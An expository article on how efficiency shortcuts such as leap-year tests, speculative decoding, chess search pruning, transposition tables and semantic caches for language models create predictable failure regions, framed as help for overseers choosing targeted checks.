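# Failure regions created by a system's own efficiency shortcuts

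## What an efficiency shortcut is and where it can fail

An efficiency shortcut is a procedure that a computer system runs to save time, memory or electricity, in place of a fuller one that would give the reference answer. For example, chess programs skip some moves, web servers send stored pages, and engineers shrink neural networks or cut their reasoning short. Each shortcut relies on an assumption, and where the assumption is false the system can go wrong, often in the same way every time. This matters to an overseer, a person or system that must judge another system's work but cannot redo all of it. If an overseer could predict the kinds of failure from the shortcut's design, a few targeted checks might replace many random ones.

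Leap years offer a small example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A programmer can save a few instructions by testing only for divisibility by 4. This shorter rule gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, but the wrong one for 1700, 1800, 1900, 2100 and the other exceptional century years listed in Microsoft's *Method to determine whether a year is a leap year*. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 counted 1900 as a leap year, which, according to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, made leap years easier to handle and harmed almost no calculations. Microsoft copied the error into Excel so that the two programs could share files, and Excel still returns the wrong weekday for dates before 1 March 1900.

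The reference computation is the fuller procedure that the shortcut replaces, in this case the full calendar rule. The justifying assumption is the claim that must hold for the shortcut to do no harm, in this case that nobody will ask about an exceptional century year. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the shortcut gives a worse answer than the reference computation. A failure class is a type of input inside the failure region that someone can describe in advance, such as century years not divisible by 400. Many shortcuts also have a trigger, the condition under which the system applies them during a computation. For example, a chess program may cut its analysis short only when one side is far ahead. The divide-by-4 rule has no trigger because it replaces the full rule for every year.

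The reference computation may be wrong about the world. A chess program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth can still misjudge a position, and a shortcut that copies the misjudgement has not failed in the sense used here. Software testers use the term "failure region" slightly differently. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines it as a set of failing inputs that some change to the program fixes exactly, where a program fails when it departs from its specification. Comparing a shortcut with a reference computation doesn't require a specification, but it misses every error they share.

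### Sound and unsound shortcuts

Some shortcuts are sound, meaning there is a proof that they never change the answer. The standard example is alpha-beta pruning, which several researchers invented independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Its reference computation is minimax search, in which the program looks ahead through moves and replies to a set depth, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (Hsu, 2025) gives a small example in which the first move is worth 15 and the opponent has a reply to the second move that limits its value to 10. The opponent's other replies can only lower that value, so the program can reject the second move without examining them. With 36 moves in every position, a minimax search four moves deep scores about 1.7 million final positions. To find the same value, alpha-beta needs to score fewer than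 3,000 if it happens to try the best moves first.

Hsu contrasts exact methods of this kind with heuristics that cut a branch because it looks hopeless. These heuristics are unsound because the branch is probably irrelevant but has not been proved so. Forward pruning, in which a program discards moves without proof that they are irrelevant, is one example.

Language models have sound and unsound shortcuts too. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so one hard question can take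 thousands of runs.

Speculative decoding makes those runs faster. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them all in a single pass. Each drafted token is accepted with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the target's probability for that token and q is the draft's. Suppose the target gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the draft gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A drafted "yes" is accepted two times in three, so "yes" is output 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 of the time. A drafted "no" is always accepted, which contributes 0.1. In the remaining 0.3 of cases, a drafted "yes" is rejected and replaced with a token that the target gives a higher probability than the draft does. Here that can only be "no", which brings its total to 0.4. The output probabilities therefore match the target's exactly, as they would with any draft model.

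Engineers can save more by loosening the rule, for instance by accepting any drafted token to which the target gives a high enough probability, but this version is unsound. For one such method, *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an accuracy loss of 6.67 percentage points on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The loss was only 0.38 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so testing on those problems alone would have shown almost no loss.

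*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) points out that even the proof for the strict rule has a justifying assumption, exact arithmetic, which real hardware violates by rounding. *Evaluating Losslessness in Speculative Decoding Under Finite-Precision Inference* (Koziev, Sinev and Oseledets, 2026) compared the output of a system whose designers describe it as strictly lossless with the plain model's output on 1,190 prompts. Every output matched token for token with 32-bit numbers, but 45% did with BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. The BF16 match rate was 88% for correcting English grammar and 12% for writing English stories, where a model more often has several continuations of similar probability.

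Those figures fit a failure class one could guess from the mechanism, since a small rounding error can change the choice of token only where the leading candidates are nearly tied. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) checked this on a small model. Verifying four tokens at a time changed 90 of 150 outputs, and all 90 first diverged at a near-tie. However, Koziev and colleagues saw no systematic drop in task scores, so a changed output is not necessarily worse, and a mismatch alone does not put an input in the failure region.

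### Where the trigger fired

Two facts of elementary logic help to organise the evidence about unsound shortcuts. They are not an established theory of how AI systems fail, and only evidence can show how useful they are for a given system.

A system applies a conditional shortcut only when an identifiable trigger occurs. If the trigger never occurs while the system works on an input, every step is the same as in the reference computation, and so is the answer. The failure region therefore lies within the set of inputs for which the trigger occurred at least once. Software engineers reason in the same way when they retest a modified program. In *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), Rothermel and Harrold proved that, under certain conditions, their method of selecting old tests that run changed code finds every old test that can expose a fault in the new version, though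 it also selects some that cannot.

The bound on where a shortcut can fail depends on what counts as "the computation". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change to the company's programming assistant. When a user resumed a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so a reply could suffer even if the user had typed something a minute before. The problem could occur only in sessions with an idle hour, so the bound held for whole sessions but not for single turns.

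The bound is also weak when the trigger fires at least once on nearly every input, as it does in a deep search. Suppose a game program examines ten thousand positions before it moves, and the trigger fires at one position in a thousand, independently. The chance that it never fires is 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Chess programs examine millions of positions, and some of their shortcuts, such as null-move pruning, fire far more often than once in a thousand positions.

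Most of those firings do no damage, and Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain why in terms of ordinary bugs. A bug causes a failure only if the program executes the faulty code, the code corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Similarly, a shortcut causes a failure only if its trigger fires, the assumption that justifies it is false in that case, and the wrong intermediate result affects the final output. In Hsu's example, if a shortcut scores the reply worth 10 as 12, the program still prefers the first move, at 15, so the error doesn't change its choice. If the shortcut scores that reply as 20, and the opponent's other replies are all worth more than 15, the program plays the wrong move.

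Voas and Miller estimate each stage by experiment, counting how often random inputs reach a line of code, how often an altered version of the line changes the internal state, and how often a corrupted value changes the output. An overseer could test a shortcut the same way and would get a much tighter estimate than the trigger gives, but would have to run the system many times rather than just read its design.

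### What the shortcut throws away

The other fact shows where a shortcut must fail. Let f(x) be the reference answer to an input x. Suppose the shortcut reduces x to a summary h(x) and computes its answer, g(h(x)), from the summary alone. If two inputs have the same summary but different reference answers, the shortcut gives both the same answer, so it is wrong on at least one of them no matter how much g is improved.

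An online shop might work out each price once, store it, and then look it up by product. A lamp costs 120 euros in a country with a 20% sales tax and 100 euros in a country without one.

| Customer's request, x | What the cache looks at, h(x) | Reference price, f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, country with the tax | Lamp | 120 |
| Lamp, country without the tax | Lamp | 100 |

The cache holds only one price under "lamp", so one of these customers sees the wrong price. WP Rocket's *WooCommerce displays the wrong prices*, a help page for a caching tool, covers real shops where prices appear sometimes with tax and sometimes without after the owner turns caching on, usually because the tax display depends on the customer's address. Fielding et al. (2022), in *HTTP Caching*, the technical standard for storing web responses, note that many caches look only at the page's URL. The standard also lets a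 server name other details of a request that must match before a cache reuses a response. This applies the general repair, which is to put the missing information back into h.

The argument also gives an error rate if we know something about the traffic. If 90% of the lamp's customers live in the country with the tax, the best single price is wrong for the other 10%. An actual cache does worse because it keeps the price for whichever customer came first after the last entry expired. If customers arrive in random order, the stored price is wrong for 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of those who get a stored answer.

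This result is stronger than the trigger bound, but using it requires knowing what h is and finding two inputs that h maps to the same summary and f maps to different outputs. Both are easy for a price cache, because the key is in the code. They are much harder when a trained network produces the summary. A shortcut may also keep all the relevant information and still compute badly with it, and this argument cannot be used to detect that failure.

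### Conditional and global shortcuts

A global shortcut changes the system for every input. Examples include removing weights from a neural network and distillation, which replaces a model with another trained on its outputs. The trigger bound is useless here because the change applies to every input. The information argument does not carry over easily either. A network with half its weights removed still receives the whole input, so there is no obvious h to examine. The network has lost some detail of the function it used to compute, and the list of deleted weights does not show which inputs depended on that detail.

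Two common terms each cover both conditional and global shortcuts. "Pruning" can mean discarding moves in a game search, which is usually conditional, or setting some of a network's weights to zero, which is global. "Early stopping" can mean ending a network's training before it fits the training examples as closely as it could, which fixes the weights for every later input. It can also mean ending a chain of thought before the model finishes, which happens only when the reasoning reaches a limit or passes some test of readiness to answer. The two mechanisms that share each name have little in common, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

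Tests tend to miss the damage from the two kinds of shortcut for different reasons. In the same weeks as the bug with idle sessions, Anthropic made two changes that affected ordinary use of its assistant. It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and later it told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Internal tests of the lower effort showed slightly weaker results on most tasks, which seemed an acceptable tradeoff until users complained. Several weeks of testing showed no loss from the word limit, but one test in a broader set run afterwards showed a 3% drop. Such damage is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation because it is small and spread across many tasks.

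Deleting the reasoning caused more severe damage, but in fewer cases. The assistant became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool, but only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The change had passed code reviews, automated tests and trial use by staff. An overseer who knew only the trigger could have written a test that left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns, but would not have known from the trigger alone that there was a bug to find.

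### Class, frequency and individual cases

Predicting a shortcut's failures can mean naming the class of inputs that fail, estimating how often failures will occur, or identifying which individual inputs will fail. For leap years, the rule gives the class and a complete list of cases. For the price cache, the key shows that the class is customers whose tax differs from that of the customer for whom the shop calculated the stored price, but the frequency depends on the traffic, and the individual cases depend on the order in which customers arrive. For rounding in language models, the class can also be identified, but finding out which outputs change requires running both computations, which eliminates the shortcut's savings.

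Frequency is separate from class because it depends on how people use the system. Frankl and colleagues write the probability of failure as the sum of Q(t) over all failing inputs t, where Q(t) is the probability that t turns up in use. Excel's weekday error has the same failure region on every computer, but it will almost never appear in a company's invoices and will affect page after page of a parish register from January 1900. Frankl and colleagues also warn that testers who look for failures may find many that almost never occur in operation, and that fixing those barely improves the program. A correctly predicted class may therefore matter very little. It can quickly come to matter a great deal if an opponent learns of it and starts choosing inputs to match, because that changes Q even though the failure region stays the same.

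## Depth limits and move pruning in chess programs

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one player) and scores the position it has reached. A static evaluation function computes this score by adding up features such as the remaining pieces, without looking further ahead. The reference computation is a search to the end of the game, and the justifying assumption is that the score at the stopping point is close to what further play would give.

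A depth-limited search can misjudge a position when something is about to happen just past the limit. A program that looks one ply ahead and counts pieces will take a guarded rook with its queen, because it counts before the opponent recaptures. Berliner (1973) named this error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), cites examples from game programs going back to 1952.

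### What quiescence search repairs and what it leaves

The usual fix is quiescence search. At the depth limit, the program tries sequences of captures before it scores the position, so it finds the recapture that takes the queen. This introduces the assumption that only captures will change the balance soon after the limit.

Berliner gives a position where that is false. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) presents it in modern notation, where B stands for bishop, a square alone, such as c4, is a pawn move, and three dots mark a move by Black. A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. White cannot save the bishop, because if it retreats to b3, Black traps it by pushing another pawn to c4. A program that searches three plies and then tries captures detects this loss, because the capture of the bishop comes next after Bb3 and ...c4.

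The program next examines e5, a pawn move attacking Black's knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then plays Bb3, which uses up the third ply. Black now has no capture that wins the bishop, since the move that traps it, ...c4, is not a capture. The program scores this line as the loss of one pawn and plays e5. On the next turn the bishop is still lost, and the same calculation leads the program to give up a rook for a bishop before retreating to b3. White loses this material and then the trapped bishop as well. Berliner had seen programs continue this way for five or six moves, turning a position in which they were well ahead into a hopeless one.

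The depth limit stops nearly every line of play, so knowing where it applies does little to locate the failures. It is more useful to know what information the shortcut discards. A position where the bishop is safe on b3 and one where ...c4 will trap it can have the same pieces and possible captures, and a program that scores only those things will rate the two positions equally. Berliner wrote that for such a program "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist".

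Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program extended each new best line by two plies to check that the reason for preferring it still held. This is enough to find ...c4 in the bishop position. Berliner worked out from the design that the extension could handle one-move threats but not threats that take two or more moves. He added that programmers usually didn't notice this limit because their programs were still too weak for two-move threats to be a major concern.

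Another repair, used in many programs, is to search one ply deeper after each check, so that a run of checks doesn't use up the search depth. Hyatt (2006), in *What is horizon effect?*, names checks and captures as the most common delaying moves. A player whose queen is trapped can keep giving check until the search reaches its depth limit, and the score then leaves out the loss of the queen.

The horizon effect can also lead a program to the right move. In *Darkness on the Horizon (2)*, Friedel (2020) recalls giving a difficult chess study to one of the best table-top computers in 1983. After an hour and a half, it chose the correct first move, a knight sacrifice. A reader then moved White's king and knight to other squares and showed that the computer had not found the checkmate that the sacrifice made possible. The sacrifice had only pushed the promotion of a black pawn past the depth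 limit. After a full night of calculation, the computer went back to a losing move. Checking only its first answer would not have revealed the error.

### Null-move pruning and zugzwang

In quiescence search, the side to move may decline every capture and keep the score it already has. This is safe only if some quiet move is at least as good as doing nothing. Null-move pruning, a much more powerful shortcut, rests on the same idea. Until the mid-1970s, most programs used forward pruning, examining only the moves that looked plausible, and they frequently lost to programs that examined every move. Null-move pruning brought forward pruning back. Heinz (1999) reviewed the latest world championships and found that exhaustive programs had lost their dominance around 1990, when the null move became popular.

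Alpha-beta search abandons a branch once the side to move can reach a score called beta, at which the opponent would have avoided the position by playing differently earlier. Null-move pruning tries to establish this cheaply:

1. The program lets the side to move pass, which the rules of chess forbid.
2. It searches the resulting position R plies less deeply than it would after a real move.
3. If the score still reaches beta, it abandons the branch without trying any real move.

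With ten plies left and R = 2, for example, the program searches only seven plies after the pass, instead of the nine it would search after a real move. The conclusion holds if some legal move is at least as good as passing and the shallower search doesn't miss a threat that the full search would find.

Positions that violate the first of these conditions form a failure class that chess players called zugzwang long before computers. In zugzwang, every legal move does harm and the player would rather pass. In the simplest case, White has a king on e5 and a pawn on d4, and Black has a king on c4 and a pawn on d5. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. If it is White's turn, the pawn cannot move and the king cannot take the guarded pawn. The king has five legal moves (to d6, e6, f6, f5 and f4), and each leaves the d4 pawn unguarded. Black takes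 it and wins by promoting the remaining pawn.

If White passes instead, Black has the same problem. Every black king move abandons the d5 pawn, and White takes it and wins. The null-move search therefore returns a winning score for White, and the program prunes the branch as good for White, even though White is lost. *Verified Null-Move Pruning* (David-Tabibi and Netanyahu, 2002) explains that the score after a pass is supposed to be a lower bound on what the side to move can get, but in zugzwang it is an upper bound.

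Programmers added guards that stop a program from passing in certain positions. A typical program does not pass when its side has only a king and pawns, because zugzwang is common in such endings. In the forum thread *Null Move Beta=0*, chess programmers note that this guard prevents the null move in the position above. Programs also do not pass when in check, because the resulting position would be illegal, or twice in a row, because two passes lead back to the same position.

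The pawn guard checks which pieces are left because that is easier than detecting zugzwang, so it misses zugzwangs that involve pieces other than kings and pawns. Chessprogramming wiki's *Null Move Test-Positions* lists five positions where null moves may fail because of zugzwang, and in four of them both sides still have such pieces. In one, each side has a king, a queen and a rook, and the best move is a quiet king move.

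Chessprogramming wiki's *Double Null Move* describes an alternative that Vincent Diepeveen proposed in 1997, in which the program allows two passes in a row. In the pawn position, White passes, Black passes back, and White has to move after all, so the search finds the loss. However, the program searches the repeated position 2R + 2 plies shallower, which may be too shallow to detect the zugzwang.

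### Checking the null move

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu tested another remedy. When the score after a pass reaches beta, their program shortens the remaining search by one ply and continues with real moves instead of abandoning the branch, using ordinary null-move pruning further down. If the score from these moves also reaches beta, the program abandons the branch. Otherwise, it treats the position as zugzwang and searches again at the original depth.

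They compared this version, with R = 3, to ordinary null-move pruning in their research program Genesis. The sets of positions in the table come from a book of tactical exercises by Yakov Neishtadt, the collection *Winning Chess Sacrifices*, and two lists of forced checkmates.

| Test set and search depth | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 | Verified, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 Neishtadt positions, 10 plies: solved | 71 | 66 | 65 | 71 |
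| Same set: positions searched, billions | 11.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 999 sacrifice positions, 10 plies: solved | not run | 850 | 849 | 866 |
| Same set: positions searched, billions | not run | 11.6 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| 434 mates in four, 8 plies: solved | 433 | 385 | 379 | 431 |
| 353 mates in five, 10 plies: solved | 347 | 292 | 286 | 340 |

In 11-ply searches of a further 869 middlegame positions, verification examined 51 billion positions, compared with 105 billion for R = 2. At nine plies on the Neishtadt set, however, verification solved 60 positions, while R = 2 solved 62.

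These results provide little evidence about zugzwang, because David-Tabibi and Netanyahu had removed every position in which either side had only a king and pawns. They mostly measure how often the shallower search misses a threat. A mate in four takes seven plies, so a full search to eight plies can find all 434 mates. With R = 2, the program missed 49.

For example, White might sacrifice a rook and then make a quiet move that threatens mate. Black is now a rook ahead and has the move. The program lets Black pass, the shortened search stops before the mate, and Black's score stays high enough for the program to abandon the line. Programs don't pass when in check, so this problem shouldn't affect an attack made entirely of checks, and most of the missed mates probably include at least one quiet move by the attacker. Zugzwang is the most obvious type of failure caused by passing, but the loss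 of R plies probably does more damage in ordinary middlegames.

In 100 games between two versions of Genesis, the version with verification scored 68.5 points against the version with R = 2. That margin is equivalent to about 135 points on the Elo scale, on which chess players are rated, and is too large to put down to chance. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, later reported a very different result in the forum discussion *Null-moves and zugzwang*, where he posts as "bob". He added a simple verification search to Crafty and varied its settings over tens of thousands of games. The version that verified most often was 30 Elo points weaker, and the loss shrank towards zero as verification became rarer. When he deleted the verification code from Stockfish, now the leading conventional chess program, it seemed to gain one or two Elo points.

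The programs and the details of the verification differed, so Hyatt's result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the program. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's programmers, accepted that verification added nothing to playing strength but wanted to keep it. Without it, he argued, the program will never find some simple wins, even with unlimited time. Hyatt replied that he cared only about strength in games. Positions that need this kind of repair are rare, so a test that counts only wins and losses will favour removing it.

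### Late move reductions and futility pruning

Two further shortcuts depend on judging moves before searching them fully. In late move reductions, the program sorts the moves by how promising they look, partly using stored results from earlier searches. It searches the first few to full depth and the later ones less deeply. If a later move scores higher in its shallow search than the best move so far, the program searches it again at full depth. This assumes that a good move far down the list will still look good in a shallower search.

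Chess programs search low-ranked moves less deeply, which can make them miss a quiet sacrifice. Such a move ranks low because it gives up material without a capture or a check, and the shallow search may end before the attack gains anything in return. The reduction usually only delays finding the move, because with more time the program searches everything more deeply and even the shortened search eventually reaches the gain. Late move pruning is riskier because it skips moves entirely. According to *General terms*, a glossary in Stockfish's documentation, the program can drop all remaining quiet moves after searching the first few.

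Futility pruning applies near the end of a line. Suppose the side to move can already get a draw elsewhere, worth 0, and is five pawns behind in the current position. If the program assumes that no quiet move gains more than three pawns, it skips them all, because none could bring the score up to 0. According to the glossary, the assumption is that quiet moves don't tend to improve a position significantly. Some do, such as one that traps a queen or threatens a mate the opponent cannot stop. Stockfish uses futility pruning only when a limited number of plies remain, a restriction its programmers consider important for finding mates.

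### Playing against the depth limit

People who knew how chess programs worked could lead them into mistakes. Friedel tested a popular 1983 chess computer, the CC Sensory 9, on a position that White should lose. White could take a knight in the corner, but Black's king and pawns would then win easily. Friedel declined the knight and moved the king one square away. The computer now found that its natural winning move would let White come back and take the knight, so it gave up a pawn to push the capture past its depth limit. Two moves later it gave up another, and the game was a draw. The trick required some knowledge of how deep the computer searched. If the king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found that it couldn't save the knight, ignored the threat and won.

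In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura exploited a different weakness to beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in a game with three minutes for each player. According to SamCopeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Nakamura closed the position and twice gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka took too many risks to avoid that draw and lost. The game lasted 271 moves, according to michechess89's *Nakamura CRUSHES Rybka in 271 Moves (+ Video)*.

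The program's scoring could have led to this. Rybka had more material, so it scored its position as better than a draw. Once the draw came within the depth limit, a pawn move or a sacrifice that restarted the count could score better than waiting, even if it ruined the position. Rybka had similar trouble in a handicap match against the grandmaster Vadim Milov. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* calls one game, in which the position closed up early, a disaster for the program.

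Deeper search dealt with the first kind of trick. A single pawn sacrifice can hide a loss from a program that searches a few plies, but hiding the loss from a program that searches 30 or 40 plies takes a very long series of delaying moves. When Friedel tried to recreate another of his 1983 traps for a web article, the engine on the page won easily even with only a thousandth of a second per move.

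Searching deeper helps a program less in a blocked position, because the fifty-move draw can be 100 plies away. The hardest part for a human player is probably surviving long enough to block the position. McShane (2025) reports in *Man and machine* that a version of the program Leela Chess Zero beat Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, 14–2 in online blitz, even though it started every game without one of its knights.

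### Zugzwang and fortresses in Stockfish

Stockfish still uses null-move pruning, and a July 2026 change listed in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) adjusts the size of the reduction. The reduction is now far larger than the two or three plies used in 2002. In one recent version of the code, when 18 plies remain, the program searches at most seven plies after a pass. Stockfish still does not pass when in check, with only a king and pawns, or twice in a row. It verifies the result only when at least 16 plies remain, so it does not verify most null moves.

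Some positions with very few moves still cause trouble. *Stockfish TI is coming* (Jouni and Martan, 2025) reports that a development version of Stockfish scores one well-known test position as a draw even at a nominal depth of 85 plies, while another engine, PlentyChess, has no difficulty with it. Black's king and both rooks cannot move, which leaves only two pawns free. One would suspect zugzwang in such a position, but the test doesn't show which of Stockfish's many shortcuts, if any, is responsible.

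A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break, however much extra material it has. McShane reports that in an April 2025 game against Leela Chess Zero, Stockfish had White and rated its position as an almost certain win. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress that White's queen and rooks could not enter, and the players agreed to a draw after 132 moves. Such failures result from a depth limit combined with an evaluation that relies heavily on material. If neither side can make progress, the only proof of a draw may lie 100 plies ahead, and the extra pieces keep the score high until the search reaches it.

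A chess engine can misjudge a position and still choose the right moves. In *CHESS#1244*, Datta discusses a locked position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which Black has a huge material advantage but cannot make progress. Engines rate it as winning for Black, yet an engine playing White finds the right moves and draws. The error would badly mislead someone relying on the engine to judge the position, but would go unnoticed by someone using it only to choose moves.

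The release notes for Stockfish 18, from January 2026, report that it evaluates fortresses and detects stalemates significantly better than earlier versions. But when Martan (2026), in *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement*, gave a March development version a study that White can draw, it still did not score the position as a draw until he had played the solution through to the eighth move. After that, it kept the correct score when he went back to the start.

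Stockfish's programmers have known about fortresses for years. A comment on *generalisation isn't actually that important*, an essay whose main example is Stockfish misjudging a blocked position, explains why they did not prioritise a fix. Every change to Stockfish has to pass a long series of games between the old and new versions. Fortresses are rare in those games, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity.

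## Caching: when a stored result is reused in the wrong place

A cache stores each result under a key and returns it whenever a later request has the same key. The returned result can be wrong if the key leaves out something the result depends on, as the shop's price cache leaves out the customer's country. Chess programs and language models also use caches, and the omissions in their keys are often harder to spot.

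### Hash signatures in chess programs

A chess program often reaches the same position through different orders of moves. To avoid repeating the search, it keeps a transposition table of each searched position's score, search depth and best move. If the position comes up again and the earlier search was deep enough, the program reuses the score. *The Graph-History Interaction* (Campbell, 1985) reports that this typically makes programs at least twice as fast.

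Comparing whole positions would take too much time and memory, so chess programs compare signatures. A program assigns a random number to each piece on each square and combines the numbers for the pieces on the board into one signature, usually 64 bits long. Chessprogramming wiki's *Transposition Table* gives an upper bound of about 10^46 for the number of reachable positions, but there are only about 1.8 × 10^19 64-bit signatures. Some positions therefore share a signature, and a program that looks up one of them may get the score of another.

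Two unrelated positions have the same b-bit signature with probability 1/2^b, so n comparisons produce n/2^b false matches on average. A billion comparisons produce about 0.23 false matches with 32-bit signatures and about 15,000 with 16-bit ones. With 64 bits, the chance of even one false match is about 1 in 18 billion.

Few programs get the full benefit of a 64-bit signature. A program uses part of the signature to choose a slot in the table, and all positions in that slot share that part, so only the other bits can tell them apart. Stockfish stores just 16 of those bits for each position. In the forum thread *Hash collision?*, syzygy (2019) calculates that, because each slot holds three positions, looking up a position that isn't in the table has a 3 in 65,536 chance of a false match, or 1 in 21,845. A billion such lookups would produce about 46,000 false matches. Enlarging the table doesn't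 lower this rate once the table is full, because every slot then contains three old positions to collide with. According to a comment in Stockfish's source code, collisions may cause "bizarre blunders", but fixing them would reduce playing strength.

Robert Hyatt and Anthony Cozzie tested how false matches affected their own programs, Crafty and Zappa. They forced one false match every 10 positions, then every 100, every 1,000 and so on, and checked whether the program chose a worse move. Hyatt, posting as bob (2020), in *hash collisions*, recalls that one false match per million positions caused no problems and one per 10,000 had very little effect. Stockfish's rate is about one per 20,000. Hyatt concludes that 32-bit signatures are more than enough, but the published article was more cautious. silentshark (2019), in *Hash collision?*, quotes its summary, according to which 32-bit signatures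 produced wrong moves and scores and 64-bit signatures did not.

A false match can also supply a move that is illegal in the new position, and playing it could corrupt the board and crash the program. Many programs check stored moves for this reason. According to Althoff in *hash collisions*, the check slows the program by about 0.7%, which is too little to measure in games.

Ken Regan explains in the University at Buffalo's *A Tricky Position For Chess Programs* why wrong scores rarely matter. As in Hsu's example, most never affect the final choice, because one side has a better alternative and avoids the position. The error usually disappears within a few levels of the search.

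An error from a false match can survive in long forcing lines, where neither side has much choice. Regan found such a position while analysing a game from the 2006 world championship match. Black can draw, but only by finding ten difficult moves in a row. Most programs score the position as a draw, but at particular table sizes some score it as nearly seven pawns better for White. Regan knows of only one high-level game that a major program lost because of a reproducible false match.

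The formula predicts how often false matches happen, and Regan's argument describes the positions where they are likely to do harm, but neither helps to find the positions that will collide. The signatures come from random numbers, so two positions that share one need not have anything else in common.

### Positions that depend on how they arose

Even a perfect signature would leave out the moves that led to the position. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Search programs usually score the first repetition as a draw, on the grounds that a side able to make progress should have done so the first time. The score of a position can therefore depend on which positions came before it. This is the graph-history interaction problem, and Campbell gives an example in which only the kings move:

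1. White's king goes to b5 and Black's king to e6. Call this position X.
2. White's king goes to a6. Call this position Y.
3. Black's king goes to d5, White's king returns to b5 and Black's king returns to e6. This is X again, so the program scores the line as a draw and stores "draw" for Y.
4. The program now tries a different first move. White's king goes to a5, Black's king to e6 and White's king to a6. This is Y, so the program reads "draw" from the table and stops.

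On the second route, X has not occurred yet. If the program kept searching, it would reach X for the first time, and White could then win by playing the king to c6. The program rejects the winning first move even though its search depth is enough to find the win.

Programmers knew about this omission from the start. Campbell quotes David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote of their program Chess 4.5, "This effect is small and we decided to ignore it." Andrew Palay, who first described the problem, found it in 3 of 300 positions in an early test. Campbell worked out that the problem requires a search of at least five plies, because it takes four to repeat a position. He also found that a program that searches the repeating line first, as in the example, can detect the loop and avoid storing unsafe scores from inside it. If it searches the other line first, there is no repetition to detect when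 it stores the score, and Campbell had no remedy for that case.

Adding the path to the key would cure both cases, but it would also destroy most of the savings, since two routes to the same position would never match. Researchers who did this for Go on a 4 × 4 board found that the search became more than 1,000 times larger. Kishimoto and Müller (2004), in *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem*, found a cheaper way for programs that try to prove that a player can or cannot win:

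1. If a proof involved no repetition, it holds for every path, so the program reuses it freely.
2. Otherwise, the program stores the proof together with a signature of the path.
3. When it reaches the position by a new path, it replays the winning moves from the old proof to check that they still work.
4. If they don't, it searches the position as if it were new.

Replaying a proof takes much less computation than finding one. With alpha-beta search on Go problems, the repair increased the number of positions searched by 2.5%. With df-pn, a search method designed for proving wins and losses, the number fell by 1.5%.

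Without the repair, the df-pn program in checkers gave an incorrect disproof, meaning a demonstration that a player cannot win, for 18 of the 144 positions it reported as solved. In Go, its results were all correct, but 2 of its 136 proofs were faulty. As with hash signatures, most of the bad entries caused no visible errors. In the alpha-beta Go tests, the repaired program detected 4,174 flawed table entries, while the unrepaired one produced only three faulty proofs.

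Kishimoto and Müller's guarantee covers proved wins and losses but not the estimated scores that a chess program uses for almost every position, so playing programs still face the problem. A rare misjudged draw may be acceptable to someone who only wants a good move, but a single bad entry can invalidate a claim that a game is solved.

### Semantic caches for language models

Companies that run language models receive many questions that differ only in wording. A semantic cache matches these questions by meaning, because a cache that required identical text would miss most of them. A neural network turns each question into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cache then finds the stored question whose embedding is closest to that of the new one, usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same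 direction. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer without running the language model.

*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) gives "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials" as questions that should share an answer. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) say that questions about how to pause a subscription and how to cancel one should not share an answer. A negation or a changed number can also mean that similar questions need different answers. "Which of these plants are safe for cats?" and "Which of these plants are not safe for cats?" differ by one word and need opposite answers. So do questions about taking a 90 ml and a 900 ml bottle through an airport with a 100 ml limit.

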